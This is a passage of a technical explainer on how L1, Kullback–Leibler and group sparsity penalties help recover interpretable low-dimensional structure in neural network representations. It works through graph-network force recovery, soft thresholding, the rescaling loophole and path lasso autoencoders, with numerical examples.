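# Sparsity penalties for recovering interpretable low-dimensional structure in learned neural representations

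## What is recovered, and why training alone does not reveal it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Each list is a *representation* of the input, and each position in it is a *component*. Researchers usually give a network more components than the task needs, because they rarely know the right number in advance and extra components do little harm to accuracy. But what the network learns is then spread over all of them, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparsity penalty changes training to penalize every component the network uses. Researchers hope that the unneeded components will fall to zero, leaving a few that can be compared with known quantities, such as the forces in a physical system.

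Training adjusts the network's internal constants, its *weights*, in small steps that lower a single number, the *training loss*. Ordinarily the loss measures prediction error alone. A sparsity penalty adds a second term, most often built from the *L1 norm*, which is the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers: the L1 norm of (3, −1, 0) is 4. The loss then reads

loss = prediction error + λ × (average L1 norm of the representation)

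where λ, the penalty strength, sets how much the second term counts against the first. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

After training a network with a sparsity penalty, a researcher can ask which components are off, what the remaining ones represent, and how many remain. The count matters because it may be the dimension of what the network has learned, meaning the number of independent quantities the task requires.

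The technique comes from statistics. The lasso, a form of linear regression from the 1990s, puts an L1 penalty on the regression coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves a short list of predictors. Scientists later used sparse regression to look for equations. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe one such method, SINDy, which selects the fewest terms from a library of candidate functions needed to describe how a system changes over time. This works well only if the measured variables are suited to expressing the equation. When they are not, researchers have used autoencoders, networks that compress the data into a layer with few components and then reconstruct it, and run SINDy on those components. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extended work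 that some of them had begun in 2019. They penalised a representation in the middle of a network trained on a physical prediction task, then searched for formulas that reproduced the components still in use.

### Particles, messages and 100 components

Their experiment begins with simulations of four or eight particles moving in two or three dimensions under a force law that the experimenters chose. The particles interact through springs, charges, or an attraction that falls off as 1/r or 1/r². In the two-dimensional version, each particle has six input numbers. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which re-runs the four-particle case, lists them as two for position, two for velocity, a charge and a mass. The network is trained to predict every particle's acceleration at that instant, and the training data do not include the forces.

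The network is a *graph network*. It treats the particles as nodes of a graph, joins every pair with an edge, and computes its prediction in three steps.

1. An *edge function*, itself a small neural network, takes the numbers of a receiving particle and a sending particle and returns a vector, the *message*.
2. For each receiving particle, the network adds up the messages from all the others, component by component.
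3. A *node function*, a second small network, takes the receiving particle's own numbers and the summed message and returns the predicted acceleration.

Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, compares this to the sum that a gravity simulation performs. In the simulation, each pair of bodies contributes a pull, and the pulls on a body add up to a net force that changes its motion. The message corresponds to the pull, and the node function corresponds to Newton's second law, which divides the net force by the mass. The architecture does not require the edge function to compute a force, but a force would be sufficient.

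A force in the plane has two components, but the message in this experiment has 100. A readable message would have the force in two components and zeros in the other 98, and anyone can check for this because the simulator's force law is known. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish interpretation that verifies an idea about what a network might have learned from interpretation that discovers something new. The particle case is an example of verification, which is its main virtue as a test of the method.

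### Why accurate prediction leaves the force hidden

Suppose two neighbours act on a particle of mass 1, the first with force (3, 1) and the second with force (−1, 2). The net force is (2, 3), and so is the acceleration. A network whose messages equal the forces predicts this acceleration correctly if its node function returns the sum of the messages unchanged.

Instead of each force itself, a second network could send the sum of the force's x and y components, and the x component minus the y component.

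| | Messages equal to the forces | Mixed messages |
|---|---|---|
| From neighbour 1 | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| From neighbour 2 | (−1, 2) | (1, −3) |
| Sum | (2, 3) | (5, −1) |
| What the node function does | passes the sum along | takes half the sum and half the difference |
| Predicted acceleration | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

The predictions agree here and for every other set of forces, so the prediction error is the same. Yet neither component of the mixed message is the force along x or along y. Any invertible linear mixing also leaves the predictions unchanged, because mixing two messages and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then mixing. (A nonlinear recoding would generally fail. The cubes of 3 and −1 add up to 26, and no node function can recover the original sum of 2 from 26 alone.) There are infinitely many such mixings, only one of them is the readable one, and a random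 starting position does not steer training towards it.

Linear layers in general have this freedom. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) show in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that, for a network with two layers of weights W₁ and W₂ and no nonlinearity between them, W₂W₁x equals W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any rotation O, so the second layer can undo any rotation the first applies. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms on a small two-layer network that the next layer's weights absorb a rotation of the hidden layer to within rounding error. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives an extreme example, a linear network whose hidden representations of the training items form the outline of an elephant while the network still computes the function it was trained on.

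The graph network allows even more kinds of mixing, because the node function also receives the particle's own input values. The mixing can therefore differ between receiving particles, as long as it depends only on those values. Tan and colleagues found a mild form of this with two of their force laws, where the formulas they extracted from the messages lacked the receiving particle's mass. The mass could be missing because the network predicts exactly as well when the edge function computes accelerations and the node function only passes on their sum as when the edge function computes forces and the node function divides their sum by the mass.

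A fixed linear mixing of the forces, the same for every particle, cannot explain the messages that Cranmer and colleagues' network learned without a penalty. They took the message components with the largest variance, as many as there are force components, and fitted each to a linear combination of the true force components. They measured each fit by R², the share of the message component's variance that it explains, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A fixed linear mixing would have given an R² of 1 for every component, but across eight simulations R² for the unpenalised network was between 0.000 and 0.036. These low values may be partly due to a mixing that changes with the receiving particle, which a single linear fit cannot capture.

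The spare components are another possible explanation. We can add a third component to the mixed messages above that holds a quantity g unrelated to the force, say 50 for the first neighbour and −20 for the second. If we also add g to the other two components, the messages become (54, 52, 50) and (−19, −23, −20), and their sum is (35, 29, 30). A node function can subtract the third entry from the first two to recover (5, −1) and still give the right answer, even though every message component now mostly follows g. The 98 spare components leave room for many such additions, none of which would show up in the prediction error. Cranmer and colleagues' argument that messages should be linear transformations of the forces does not rule this out, because it requires a message with exactly as many components as the force.

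Accuracy also does not indicate whether a network has recovered the force. On the planar springs, test error was 0.047 without a penalty and 0.045 with an L1 penalty on the messages, but only the penalised network had components that matched the force.

Cranmer and colleagues included the usual penalty on the weights, the sum of all squared weights times 10⁻⁸, in every version of the network. Rotation does not change a sum of squares, so this penalty cannot favor a readable set of axes over a rotated one. The L1 norm does change under rotation, so penalizing it can favor some axes over others. For example, the vector (1, 0) has L1 norm 1, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), with L1 norm 1.41. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists an L1 penalty on the hidden layer as one of two ways to give a small model preferred axes.

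The other way is an activation function, the simple nonlinear step that most layers apply to each component separately. This limits the argument about mixing. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists which invertible linear maps pass through the common activation functions. For the smooth functions GELU and SiLU, only reorderings of the components do. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reorderings combined with positive rescaling also do. Brown and colleagues tested this limit on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated one layer at a time just before its activation function, froze it, and retrained the layers after it. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the damage was about as large as if the frozen layers had never been trained. But networks that started from different random weights did not end up with matching components,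 so preferred axes need not be readable or the same in every run.

This limit does not apply to messages, because the last layer of the edge function has no activation function after it, the sum is linear, and the node function starts with a linear layer. The components of the message, where the force should appear, can therefore be mixed freely.

A smaller representation does not remove that freedom by itself. Tan and colleagues also trained a network on ten observed variables that were random linear combinations of the three variables of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Their network had a *bottleneck*, a layer with a small number of components set in advance, here the correct three. It recovered the shape of the motion, but only up to an arbitrary linear transformation.

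All of this assumes that the network represents the force, and it might not. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Keyon Vafa and co-authors on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Those transformers predicted planetary motion accurately, but the force law implied by their predictions changed from one sample to the next. In a case like that, there is no single law for a penalty to uncover.

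### Sparse over the dataset, or sparse for each input

"Sparse" has two meanings for a representation, and they give different answers about dimension. In *dataset-wide sparsity* a few components serve for all inputs and the rest are always off:

| Input | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
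| D | −1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In *per-input sparsity* only a few components are on for any one input, but which ones they are changes, and over the whole dataset many are in use:

| Input | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both tables contain the same eight non-zero numbers, two to a row, so the L1 penalty is the same for both. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a low penalty term which kind of sparsity the network has, and needs to check the columns. In the first table, components 2 and 4 never vary, so two numbers are enough to locate any input. In the second, every column varies, and it takes four fixed directions to represent all four rows. The two non-zero numbers in each row of that table show how many components a single input combines,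 but not how many exist in total.

For the particles, we should look for the first kind of sparsity, in which every message uses the same few components. The force between nearly every pair has both an x part and a y part, and the same two components could carry them in every message. The clearest example in Cranmer and colleagues comes from a different dataset, a dark matter simulation in which the network predicted how dense the surroundings of a clump of matter are from the clumps nearby. Under the L1 penalty, one of the 100 message components had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the other 99 were all below 10⁻⁸. Sparse autoencoders aim for per-input sparsity. They rewrite a network's representation using a large set of components, only a few of which are active for each input, and the total number used across all inputs can exceed the number of components in the original representation.

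## How an L1 penalty drives a component to zero

The effect is easiest to see with a single component. Call its value z, and suppose that prediction error alone would settle it at some value a, with the error growing as the square of the distance from a. Under an L1 penalty of strength λ, training then minimises

½(z − a)² + λ|z|

Take a to be positive. To the right of zero, the slope of this expression is z − a + λ, which vanishes at z = a − λ. That point lies to the right of zero only if a is larger than λ. If a is smaller, the slope is positive everywhere to the right of zero, so any step to the right raises the loss. To the left of zero the slope is z − a − λ, which is always negative, so a step to the left raises the loss too. The minimum is then at exactly zero. The same argument works for negative a with the signs reversed, and the two cases combine into one formula:

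z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

This rule is *soft thresholding*. It moves every value towards zero by λ, and any value that would cross zero stops there. A squared penalty, ½λz², behaves differently. Its minimum is at z = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero already. With λ = 0.5 the two penalties give:

| Value without a penalty (a) | With the L1 penalty | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
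| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The difference comes from the slopes near zero. The squared penalty has slope λz, which shrinks with z, so even a tiny benefit to prediction keeps the component nonzero. The L1 penalty has slope λ for every positive z and a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −λ to +λ. If moving a component away from zero improves prediction at a rate below λ, the component stays at zero. *Smoothing Proximal Gradient Method for General Structured Sparse Learning* (2012) notes that rounding off the corner to make optimisation easier removes the exact zeros, so someone has to choose a threshold below which to set values to zero.

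A more direct approach would be to penalise the number of non-zero components. As Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain, this leads to hard combinatorial problems even for linear models, and the L1 norm is the traditional convex substitute. (For a convex function, every local minimum is also a global one.)

The substitute has a side effect. The L1 penalty also reduces the components it keeps, from 3.0 to 2.5 and from 0.8 to 0.3, and this reduction is *shrinkage*. Both components lose 0.5, but that is 17% of the larger one and 63% of the smaller one. The ratio between them rises from 3.75 to about 8.3, whereas the squared penalty leaves it at 3.75. Since λ is both the threshold and the amount of shrinkage, a researcher who raises it to remove more components also distorts the remaining ones more. *Improving Dictionary Learning with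 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a minimal example, an autoencoder with one component that could reproduce an input of 1 perfectly but returns ½ when λ = 1. (The error term there lacks the factor ½, so the shrinkage is λ/2.)

### The same contest inside a network

A message component is an output of the edge function, so training can change it only by adjusting weights shared across all pairs of particles. For every message, the L1 penalty pulls the component towards zero with the same strength, whether it equals 5 or 0.005. Prediction error pulls the other way if a smaller component would make the predictions worse.

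We can estimate the balance between prediction error and penalty for the particles. Cranmer and colleagues averaged the error over particles and the penalty over messages, and set λ to 0.01. Four particles exchange twelve messages, so enlarging one component of one message by a small amount δ adds 0.01 × δ/12 to the loss. Let s be the sensitivity of the receiving particle's predicted acceleration to that component. If the change moves the prediction by s × δ in the right direction, it lowers the average error by s × δ/4. The component is worth keeping only if s exceeds about 0.0033.

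Changing the size of a component that carries no useful information improves some predictions and worsens others, and these effects roughly cancel over the whole dataset. The L1 penalty pulls the component towards zero in every message, so its effect adds up. Training therefore reduces the weights that produce the component until it is close to zero for all pairs of particles.

Soft thresholding is only a rough guide to the sizes of the components that remain, because Cranmer and colleagues measured prediction error by its absolute value, whose gradient, like the penalty's, has constant size. For a single prediction, minimising |z − a| + λ|z| would give z = a, with no shrinkage, if λ is below 1 and z = 0 if it is above. Over many particles, however, the same weights overshoot for some and undershoot for others, so the benefit of a larger component tapers off gradually and the penalty causes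 some shrinkage.

### Small values and exact zeros

Even when the loss is lowest at exactly zero, ordinary gradient training usually does not land there. Each step moves a component by the slope of the loss times the step size, and near zero the slope is large on both sides. With a = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, a component that starts at 0.03 goes to −0.013, then 0.048, 0.003, −0.037 and 0.027, and keeps jumping back and forth. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller but do not end them. Cranmer and colleagues reduced the step size during training, and describe an unused component under the L1 penalty as having a small absolute value, not as equal to zero.

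Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, tested this on the lasso with uncorrelated inputs, for which a formula gives the exact answer. They trained on the L1 penalty using plain gradient descent and Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Neither reached a sparse solution, even at the best of four learning rates from 0.001 to 1. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, found a related problem when they penalised the weights of neural networks. Removing the small weights after training still gave worse results than a method that handles the corner properly, so a badly chosen cut-off was not the only cause.

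One way to get exact zeros is to use a *proximal* step, which first follows the gradient of the prediction error alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold equal to the step size times λ. In the example above, the gradient moves the component from 0.03 to 0.037, and thresholding then subtracts up to 0.05, which leaves 0. On the next step, the gradient moves the component to 0.01 and thresholding returns it to 0, where it stays. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) describes soft thresholding used this way as elementwise shrinkage within each iteration.

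Ziyin and Wang's method, which they call spred, needs no special step. It replaces each penalised weight v by a product of two trainable numbers, v = u × w, and adds the ordinary squared penalty κ(u² + w²). Many pairs have the same product. For v = 0.09, the pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of squares of 0.82, while the pair 0.3 and 0.3 has only 0.18. In general

u² + w² = (|u| − |w|)² + 2|uw|

so the sum of squares is smallest when the factors have equal size, and it then equals 2|v|. The squared penalty on the factors has become an L1 penalty of strength 2κ on the product, although the loss no longer has a corner.

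The smooth version still drives a component toward zero because its two factors shrink together. When the factors are equal and close to zero, the prediction error pushes each one up at a rate of a times its current size, and the squared penalty pushes it down at 2κ times its current size. If a is below 2κ, both factors decay by a constant proportion per unit of time and approach zero without crossing it. This is the same threshold as before, with 2κ in place of λ. The product never reaches exactly zero, so Ziyin and Wang suggest stopping early and removing anything below about 10⁻⁶ in linear models or 10⁻³ in neural networks. In their lasso test, the method matched the exact solution at every level of sparsity. They also proved that the product form adds no bad local minima, because each of its local minima corresponds to one in the original L1 problem. In an image classification test, the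 method slowed training by less than 5%.

If both factors start at zero, gradient descent cannot move either, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Kolb and colleagues extended the method to products of more than two factors and found that standard starting values often failed. In one test with four factors, a network became sparse only when the learning rate was large enough, even though a smaller rate gave the same accuracy.

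These methods apply to weights, while the particle experiment penalises messages. Ziyin and Wang's version for groups of weights might be adapted to messages. It multiplies a whole group by one extra number and puts a squared penalty on both the group and the multiplier. If the group consists of all the final-layer weights and the bias that produce one message component, a multiplier of zero sets that component to zero for every pair of particles. An activation function can also produce exact zeros, but separately for each input. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes that ReLU with a bias acts as a one-sided form of soft thresholding. The messages have no activation function after the final layer, so their unneeded components cannot reach exact zero this way.

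Results can be hard to interpret even with exact zeros, because the L1 penalty can also shrink useful components almost to zero. With λ = 0.5, a component that would have been 0.51 ends up at 0.01. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on images of handwritten digits and plotted the absolute values of its components. They found no clear gap between active and inactive components, which they attributed to the L1 norm being a loose approximation to the number of non-zeros.

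### The rescaling loophole

The product u × w stays the same if we multiply u by ten and divide w by ten. In spred, this rescaling is harmless because both factors are penalized. A representation and the weights applied to it also form a product, but an L1 penalty on the representation applies to only one of the two factors.

Suppose a message is (3, 1), with L1 norm 4. If the edge function divides all its messages by ten, this one becomes (0.3, 0.1), with L1 norm 0.4. The node function can multiply the weights it applies to the summed message by ten, which leaves every predicted acceleration unchanged. The penalty has fallen tenfold without removing any component, and a larger divisor would reduce it further. Lu and colleagues make this argument in general form for an autoencoder with a linear output layer, where multiplying the representation by α and dividing the output weights by α leaves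 the reconstruction unchanged, however small α becomes.

The loophole weakens the threshold as well as the penalty. Let the next layer multiply the component by a weight c, so that what matters for prediction is the product p = cz. The loss becomes

½(p − a)² + (λ/c)|p|

which is the original problem with strength λ/c. For λ = 0.5 and c = 10, the effective strength is 0.05. The three values in the first table then become 2.95, 0.75 and 0.05, and the component that the penalty had removed is back. Shrinkage has nearly gone too, so the remaining components look more faithful even as the penalty stops selecting among them.

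If a component has no benefit (a = 0), the solution is zero at any positive penalty strength, even with rescaling, although the component may disappear more slowly. This may be why an L1 penalty can work in practice even when the loophole is only partly closed. The components that rescaling keeps from reaching zero are those with small benefits, including those that fit chance patterns in the training data, and they make the number of remaining components hard to interpret.

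### Penalising or fixing the next layer's weights

The squared penalty on the weights in Cranmer and colleagues' network, known as *weight decay*, makes the compensating increase costly, but its strength is only 10⁻⁸. To see how much this restrains, take a message component with an average absolute value of 1 that enters the node function through a single weight of 1. If we divide the component by c and multiply the weight by c, the two penalties add up to

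0.01/c + 10⁻⁸c²

This sum is smallest at c ≈ 79, where it is about 1/53 of its value at c = 1. On this estimate, weight decay stops the rescaling only after the component has shrunk by a factor of about 79, to about 0.013. The estimate is rough because the real network has 300 weights leading out of each component, and training may end before it reaches this balance. The one active component in the dark matter network had a standard deviation of about 0.01, but this could be a coincidence, since nobody knows what its size would have been without rescaling.

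Weight decay also favors merging duplicate components. If two components carry the same quantity, each at half size, and the next layer adds them with equal weights, their L1 norm equals that of one full-sized component, so the L1 penalty alone gives no reason to merge them. Once c can adjust as above, the lowest combined penalty (L1 plus weight decay) for a component grows as the two-thirds power of its contribution p. Two half-sized copies then have a total penalty of 2 × (½)^(2/3), or about 1.26 times that of a single full-sized one. Kolb and colleagues derive the same power for a weight written as a product of three factors with a squared penalty on each. Adding weight decay means choosing a second penalty strength, and Lu and colleagues warn that the results are typically sensitive to both.

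Sparse autoencoders usually close the loophole with a constraint instead. Their output layer, the *decoder*, rebuilds the input by multiplying each component by a learned vector, called a column, and adding the results. If every column must have length 1, the decoder cannot compensate for smaller components with longer columns. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* proposed this constraint in 2013, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses it with the length held at exactly 1. The constraint does not remove shrinkage, as the one-component example with an output of ½ shows.

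Constraining the decoder columns to unit length changes the effect of other penalties. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) notes that a squared penalty on such a decoder is constant, so weight decay acts only on the encoder, the part that computes the components. The constraint also affects comparisons between autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording the column lengths and input scaling, because a component value of 1 in two autoencoders need not correspond to the same change in the reconstructed representation.

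Constraining only the node function's first layer is not enough for the graph network, because later layers can undo a rescaling of the messages. Suppose we fix the length of each weight column applied to the message at 1. The edge function can still divide the messages by ten, and the node function can divide its first-layer biases and its weights on the particle's own inputs by ten. The ReLU's inputs and outputs are then ten times smaller, and the next layer can restore the prediction by multiplying its weights by ten. A constraint would have to cover the later layers too, as weight decay on all the weights already does.

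### Holding the representation on a sphere

We can also make the penalty itself independent of scale. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the ratio of the L1 norm to the *L2 norm*, the ordinary length of a vector, with both computed over one component's values across many inputs. Dividing the values by ten divides both norms by ten, so the ratio does not change.

Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, apply a similar idea across the components of a single input. They train agents on recorded movements without rewards, then specify a task by labelling a set of situations with rewards. A network called the task encoder turns each situation into a vector of d numbers, and a linear fit to these numbers estimates the reward. They rescale each vector to length √d before applying the L1 penalty, so the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking every number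 by the same factor. Adding the penalty raised the average success rate on one set of benchmarks from 38.0% to 48.4%.

On the sphere, the L1 norm has a direct interpretation. Nakshbandi and colleagues define the *effective dimension* of a vector x as

d_eff = (L1 norm of x)² / (L2 norm of x)²

The L2 norm is √d for every vector on the sphere, so the denominator is d. Rearranging gives

L1 norm of x = √(d × d_eff)

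Lowering the L1 norm is therefore the same as lowering the effective dimension. For d = 4, the vectors have length 2:

| Vector | L1 norm | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1.73, 1, 0, 0) | 2.73 | 1.87 |
| (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) | 2.83 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The effective dimension is at least 1, because squaring a sum of absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that are never negative. It is at most the number of non-zero components, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and equals that number only when those components all have the same absolute value. The vector (1.73, 1, 0, 0) has two non-zero components, but its effective dimension is less than 2 because they are unequal.

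Shrinkage of the whole vector is impossible here, since its length is fixed. Nakshbandi and colleagues also work out what happens to individual components when the penalty acts alone. The absolute value of each non-zero component changes at the rate

(L1 norm of x / d) × |x_k| − 1

The −1 is the usual constant pull towards zero. The other term keeps the vector on the sphere by scaling up each component in proportion to its size. Components larger than d divided by the L1 norm grow, and smaller nonzero ones shrink. For (1.73, 1, 0, 0) this threshold is about 1.46, and the two nonzero components change at rates of +0.18 and −0.32. On the sphere, the penalty can therefore make the largest components too large, whereas soft thresholding makes every surviving component too small. On its own, the penalty would end with a single active component, but the rest of the training loss stops it earlier.

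A squared penalty has no effect on training when the outputs lie on the sphere, because the sum of squares is d for every vector there and so its gradient is zero. Weight decay on the encoder's last layer can change the length of the output before rescaling, but it does not favour any direction.

This remedy would suit the particle messages poorly, because the magnitude of a force matters. A near neighbour exerting a force of (3, 1) and a distant one exerting (0.3, 0.1) would send identical messages after rescaling, so the node function could not recover the net force from their sum. Rescaling to a sphere suits representations in which the direction carries the information.

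The effective dimension in the identity is also computed for one vector at a time. Nakshbandi and colleagues note that their penalty does not force different situations to use the same components, so a low effective dimension for every vector guarantees only that each input's representation is sparse.

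## Choosing what to penalise and with which penalty

A researcher who wants a simpler network can choose among several penalties and which parts of the network to penalise. These choices determine what a zero means. It can mean that a message component never varies, that a component ignores one of the inputs, that an equation lacks a term, or that two units have no connection. Only the first of these makes the representation smaller.

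### L1 on messages or latent variables

The particle experiment penalises *activations*, the values the network computes for each input, rather than weights, which are the same for all inputs. Its penalty is 0.01 times the average L1 norm of the messages. An autoencoder can apply the same penalty to its *latent variables*, the components of its middle layer. A component counts as off if it stays close to zero for every input. Zero is a natural resting value for forces, because two particles that exert no force on each other need no message between them.

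The L1 penalty did not make predictions worse overall. Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network (no penalty, a bottleneck, L1 and the Kullback–Leibler penalty described below) on twelve datasets, and the L1 version had or tied for the lowest test error on nine. In the linear fits to the true force, its R² was between 0.977 and 1.000 for springs and for both attractions. For charged particles, its R² was only 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.002 in three, as low as without a penalty.

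L1 on activations is the simplest choice when the number of components is unknown and their values will be compared with known quantities. But it shrinks those values towards zero, and training can lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by making the activations smaller and the weights applied to them larger (see the previous section).

### The Kullback–Leibler penalty, where an unused component is noise

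The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To use it as a penalty, Cranmer and colleagues made the messages random. For each of the 100 components, the edge function returns a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ², so it has 200 outputs. The network then draws the component from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and adds up the drawn messages as usual. The penalty for one component of one message is its divergence from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

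KL = ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

(The formula in their paper omits the −1, which changes the penalty by a constant and has no effect on training.)

| Mean μ | Variance σ² | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.81 |

The penalty is zero only when a component is pure noise with variance 1. An unused component therefore keeps fluctuating, and the node function has to learn to ignore it. A useful component needs a mean that changes with the input and noise small enough for the node function to detect that change. Both requirements raise the penalty.

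The mean enters the formula as a square, and a squared penalty by itself does not produce zeros. The threshold comes from the noise. Suppose one component has to transmit a quantity with average 0 and variance v, its mean is proportional to that quantity, and the next layer recovers the quantity by multiplying the component by a constant. If the loss is half the average squared error plus λ times the average KL, minimising it gives two cases:

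- If v is larger than λ, the noise has variance λ/v and the mean has variance 1 − λ/v across inputs.
- If v is λ or smaller, the mean is 0 for every input and the noise has variance 1.

With λ = 0.5, a quantity with variance 2 gets through with noise of variance 0.25, while one with variance 0.4 does not get through at all.

In both cases the variance of the drawn values adds up to 1, so ranking components by this variance cannot separate the used ones from the unused ones. Cranmer and colleagues ranked the components by KL divergence instead.

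The noise also prevents the model from avoiding the penalty by rescaling. If the edge function divides a mean by ten without changing the noise, the signal becomes much harder to detect. If it also divides σ by ten, the term −½ log σ² rises by 2.3.

In the particle experiment, the KL version did worse than L1 on most measures. It had the highest test error of the four versions on all twelve datasets (1.7 against 0.045 for L1 on the planar springs), and its R² ranged from 0.185 to 0.883. Its R² was higher than L1's on the charged particles, at 0.185 and 0.425. These results do not show which form of penalty is better, because the strengths also differed, at 1 for KL and 0.01 for L1. The KL version's random messages also add noise to every prediction, and a weaker penalty would have allowed less noise in the useful components.

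The KL penalty is a reasonable choice for a network that already has random latent variables, such as a variational autoencoder, whose standard loss includes this term with weight 1. It also measures how much each component is used, regardless of the component's units, because a component's average KL is an upper bound on the information it carries about the input.

### Penalising groups

An L1 penalty treats every number separately. A *group penalty*, or group lasso, treats several numbers as one unit and penalises the length of the vector they form:

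λ × (sum over groups of the square root of the group's sum of squares)

The Euclidean length of a group has a corner only where every member is zero, so penalising it sets the members to zero together or not at all. *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2021) gives the proximal step, which multiplies every member by 1 − t/length for a threshold t, or by 0 if that factor is negative. With t = 1, the group (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the group (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, becomes (0, 0). Unlike the step for an L1 penalty, this one keeps the ratios between members of a surviving group the same.

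Grouping can also favour dataset-wide sparsity, which the L1 penalty neither favours nor discourages. In the two example tables from the first section, if each component's four values form a group, the group lengths add up to 2.99 for the table with two active components and 3.96 for the table in which all four vary. This kind of group penalty would suit the particle messages, where the same few components should be used for every pair.

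A group can also consist of the weights that produce a component. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, do this in a network they call DeepIn. It multiplies the d input variables by a d × d matrix B, which gives up to d components, and passes these to an ordinary network. The added term is

λ₁ × (sum of the lengths of B's rows) + λ₂ × (sum of the lengths of B's columns) + λ₃ × (L1 norm of the later weights)

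A zero row removes one component for all inputs, and a zero column removes one input variable from every component. The L1 term prunes the rest of the network to match. As the sample grows, the probability of selecting the smallest sufficient number of components provably approaches 1, provided that the true nonzero rows and columns are large enough and the penalty strengths lie in a suitable range. Such a guarantee is rare for neural networks, but it covers only components that are linear combinations of the inputs. A force is not a linear function of two particles' positions, so the result does not apply to the messages.

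### Path lasso, which disconnects inputs from components

The path lasso autoencoder uses the group penalty for another purpose, to make each latent variable depend on only a few inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and each direction usually mixes all the measured variables. Sparse PCA makes the directions easier to interpret by building each from only a few variables. It is still linear, and Allerbo and Jörnsten wanted a nonlinear version.

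Zeroing a few weights is not enough to make a latent variable independent of an input, because the input can reach it by many paths through the hidden layer. The value of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it, and all paths that join the same input to the same latent variable form a group. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units with weights 2 and 1, and these feed a latent variable with weights 0.5 and 3. The paths have values 1 and 3, and the strength of the connection is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. A strength of zero means that every path contains a zero weight, so the latent variable does not depend on that input.

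They train in three stages:

1. Train without the path penalty and record the strength of every connection.
2. Add the penalty, with a strength for each connection equal to λ divided by the square of its recorded strength, so that weak connections face a much larger penalty.
3. Train again without the penalty while holding the zeros in place, which lets the surviving weights recover from shrinkage.

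The table below gives R² for reconstructing unseen data. Within each row, the methods use nearly the same number of connections. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average for every example.

| Data | Inputs → latent variables | Connections kept | Path lasso | L1 on single weights | Sparse PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy clusters at the corners of a 4D cube | 4 → 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
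| Word scores from newsgroup posts | 100 → 2 | about 10 of 200 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Word scores from newsgroup posts | 100 → 25 | about 100 of 2,500 | 0.55 | 0.069 | 0.40 |
| Photographs of faces | 3,000 → 5 | about 3,770 of 15,000 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −1.2 |

Path lasso's lead over sparse PCA on the newsgroup posts is proportionally smaller with 25 latent variables than with two, which makes sense because a linear method can approximate a curved surface with enough directions. Path lasso's main drawback is the computation it requires. After each penalised step, an algorithm has to convert the reduced path values back into individual weights, and this is the slowest part of training.

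A zero in path lasso does not remove a latent variable. Allerbo and Jörnsten discourage such removal by adding another term, the *exclusive lasso*, which spreads the connections evenly over the latent variables, so they have to choose the number of latent variables themselves. By contrast, the L1 penalty on single weights left only one latent variable in use on the newsgroup posts, whether two or four were available, and that one could not separate the four topics. A penalty can leave only one latent variable in use simply because it has destroyed the rest of the representation.

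### A bottleneck of known size

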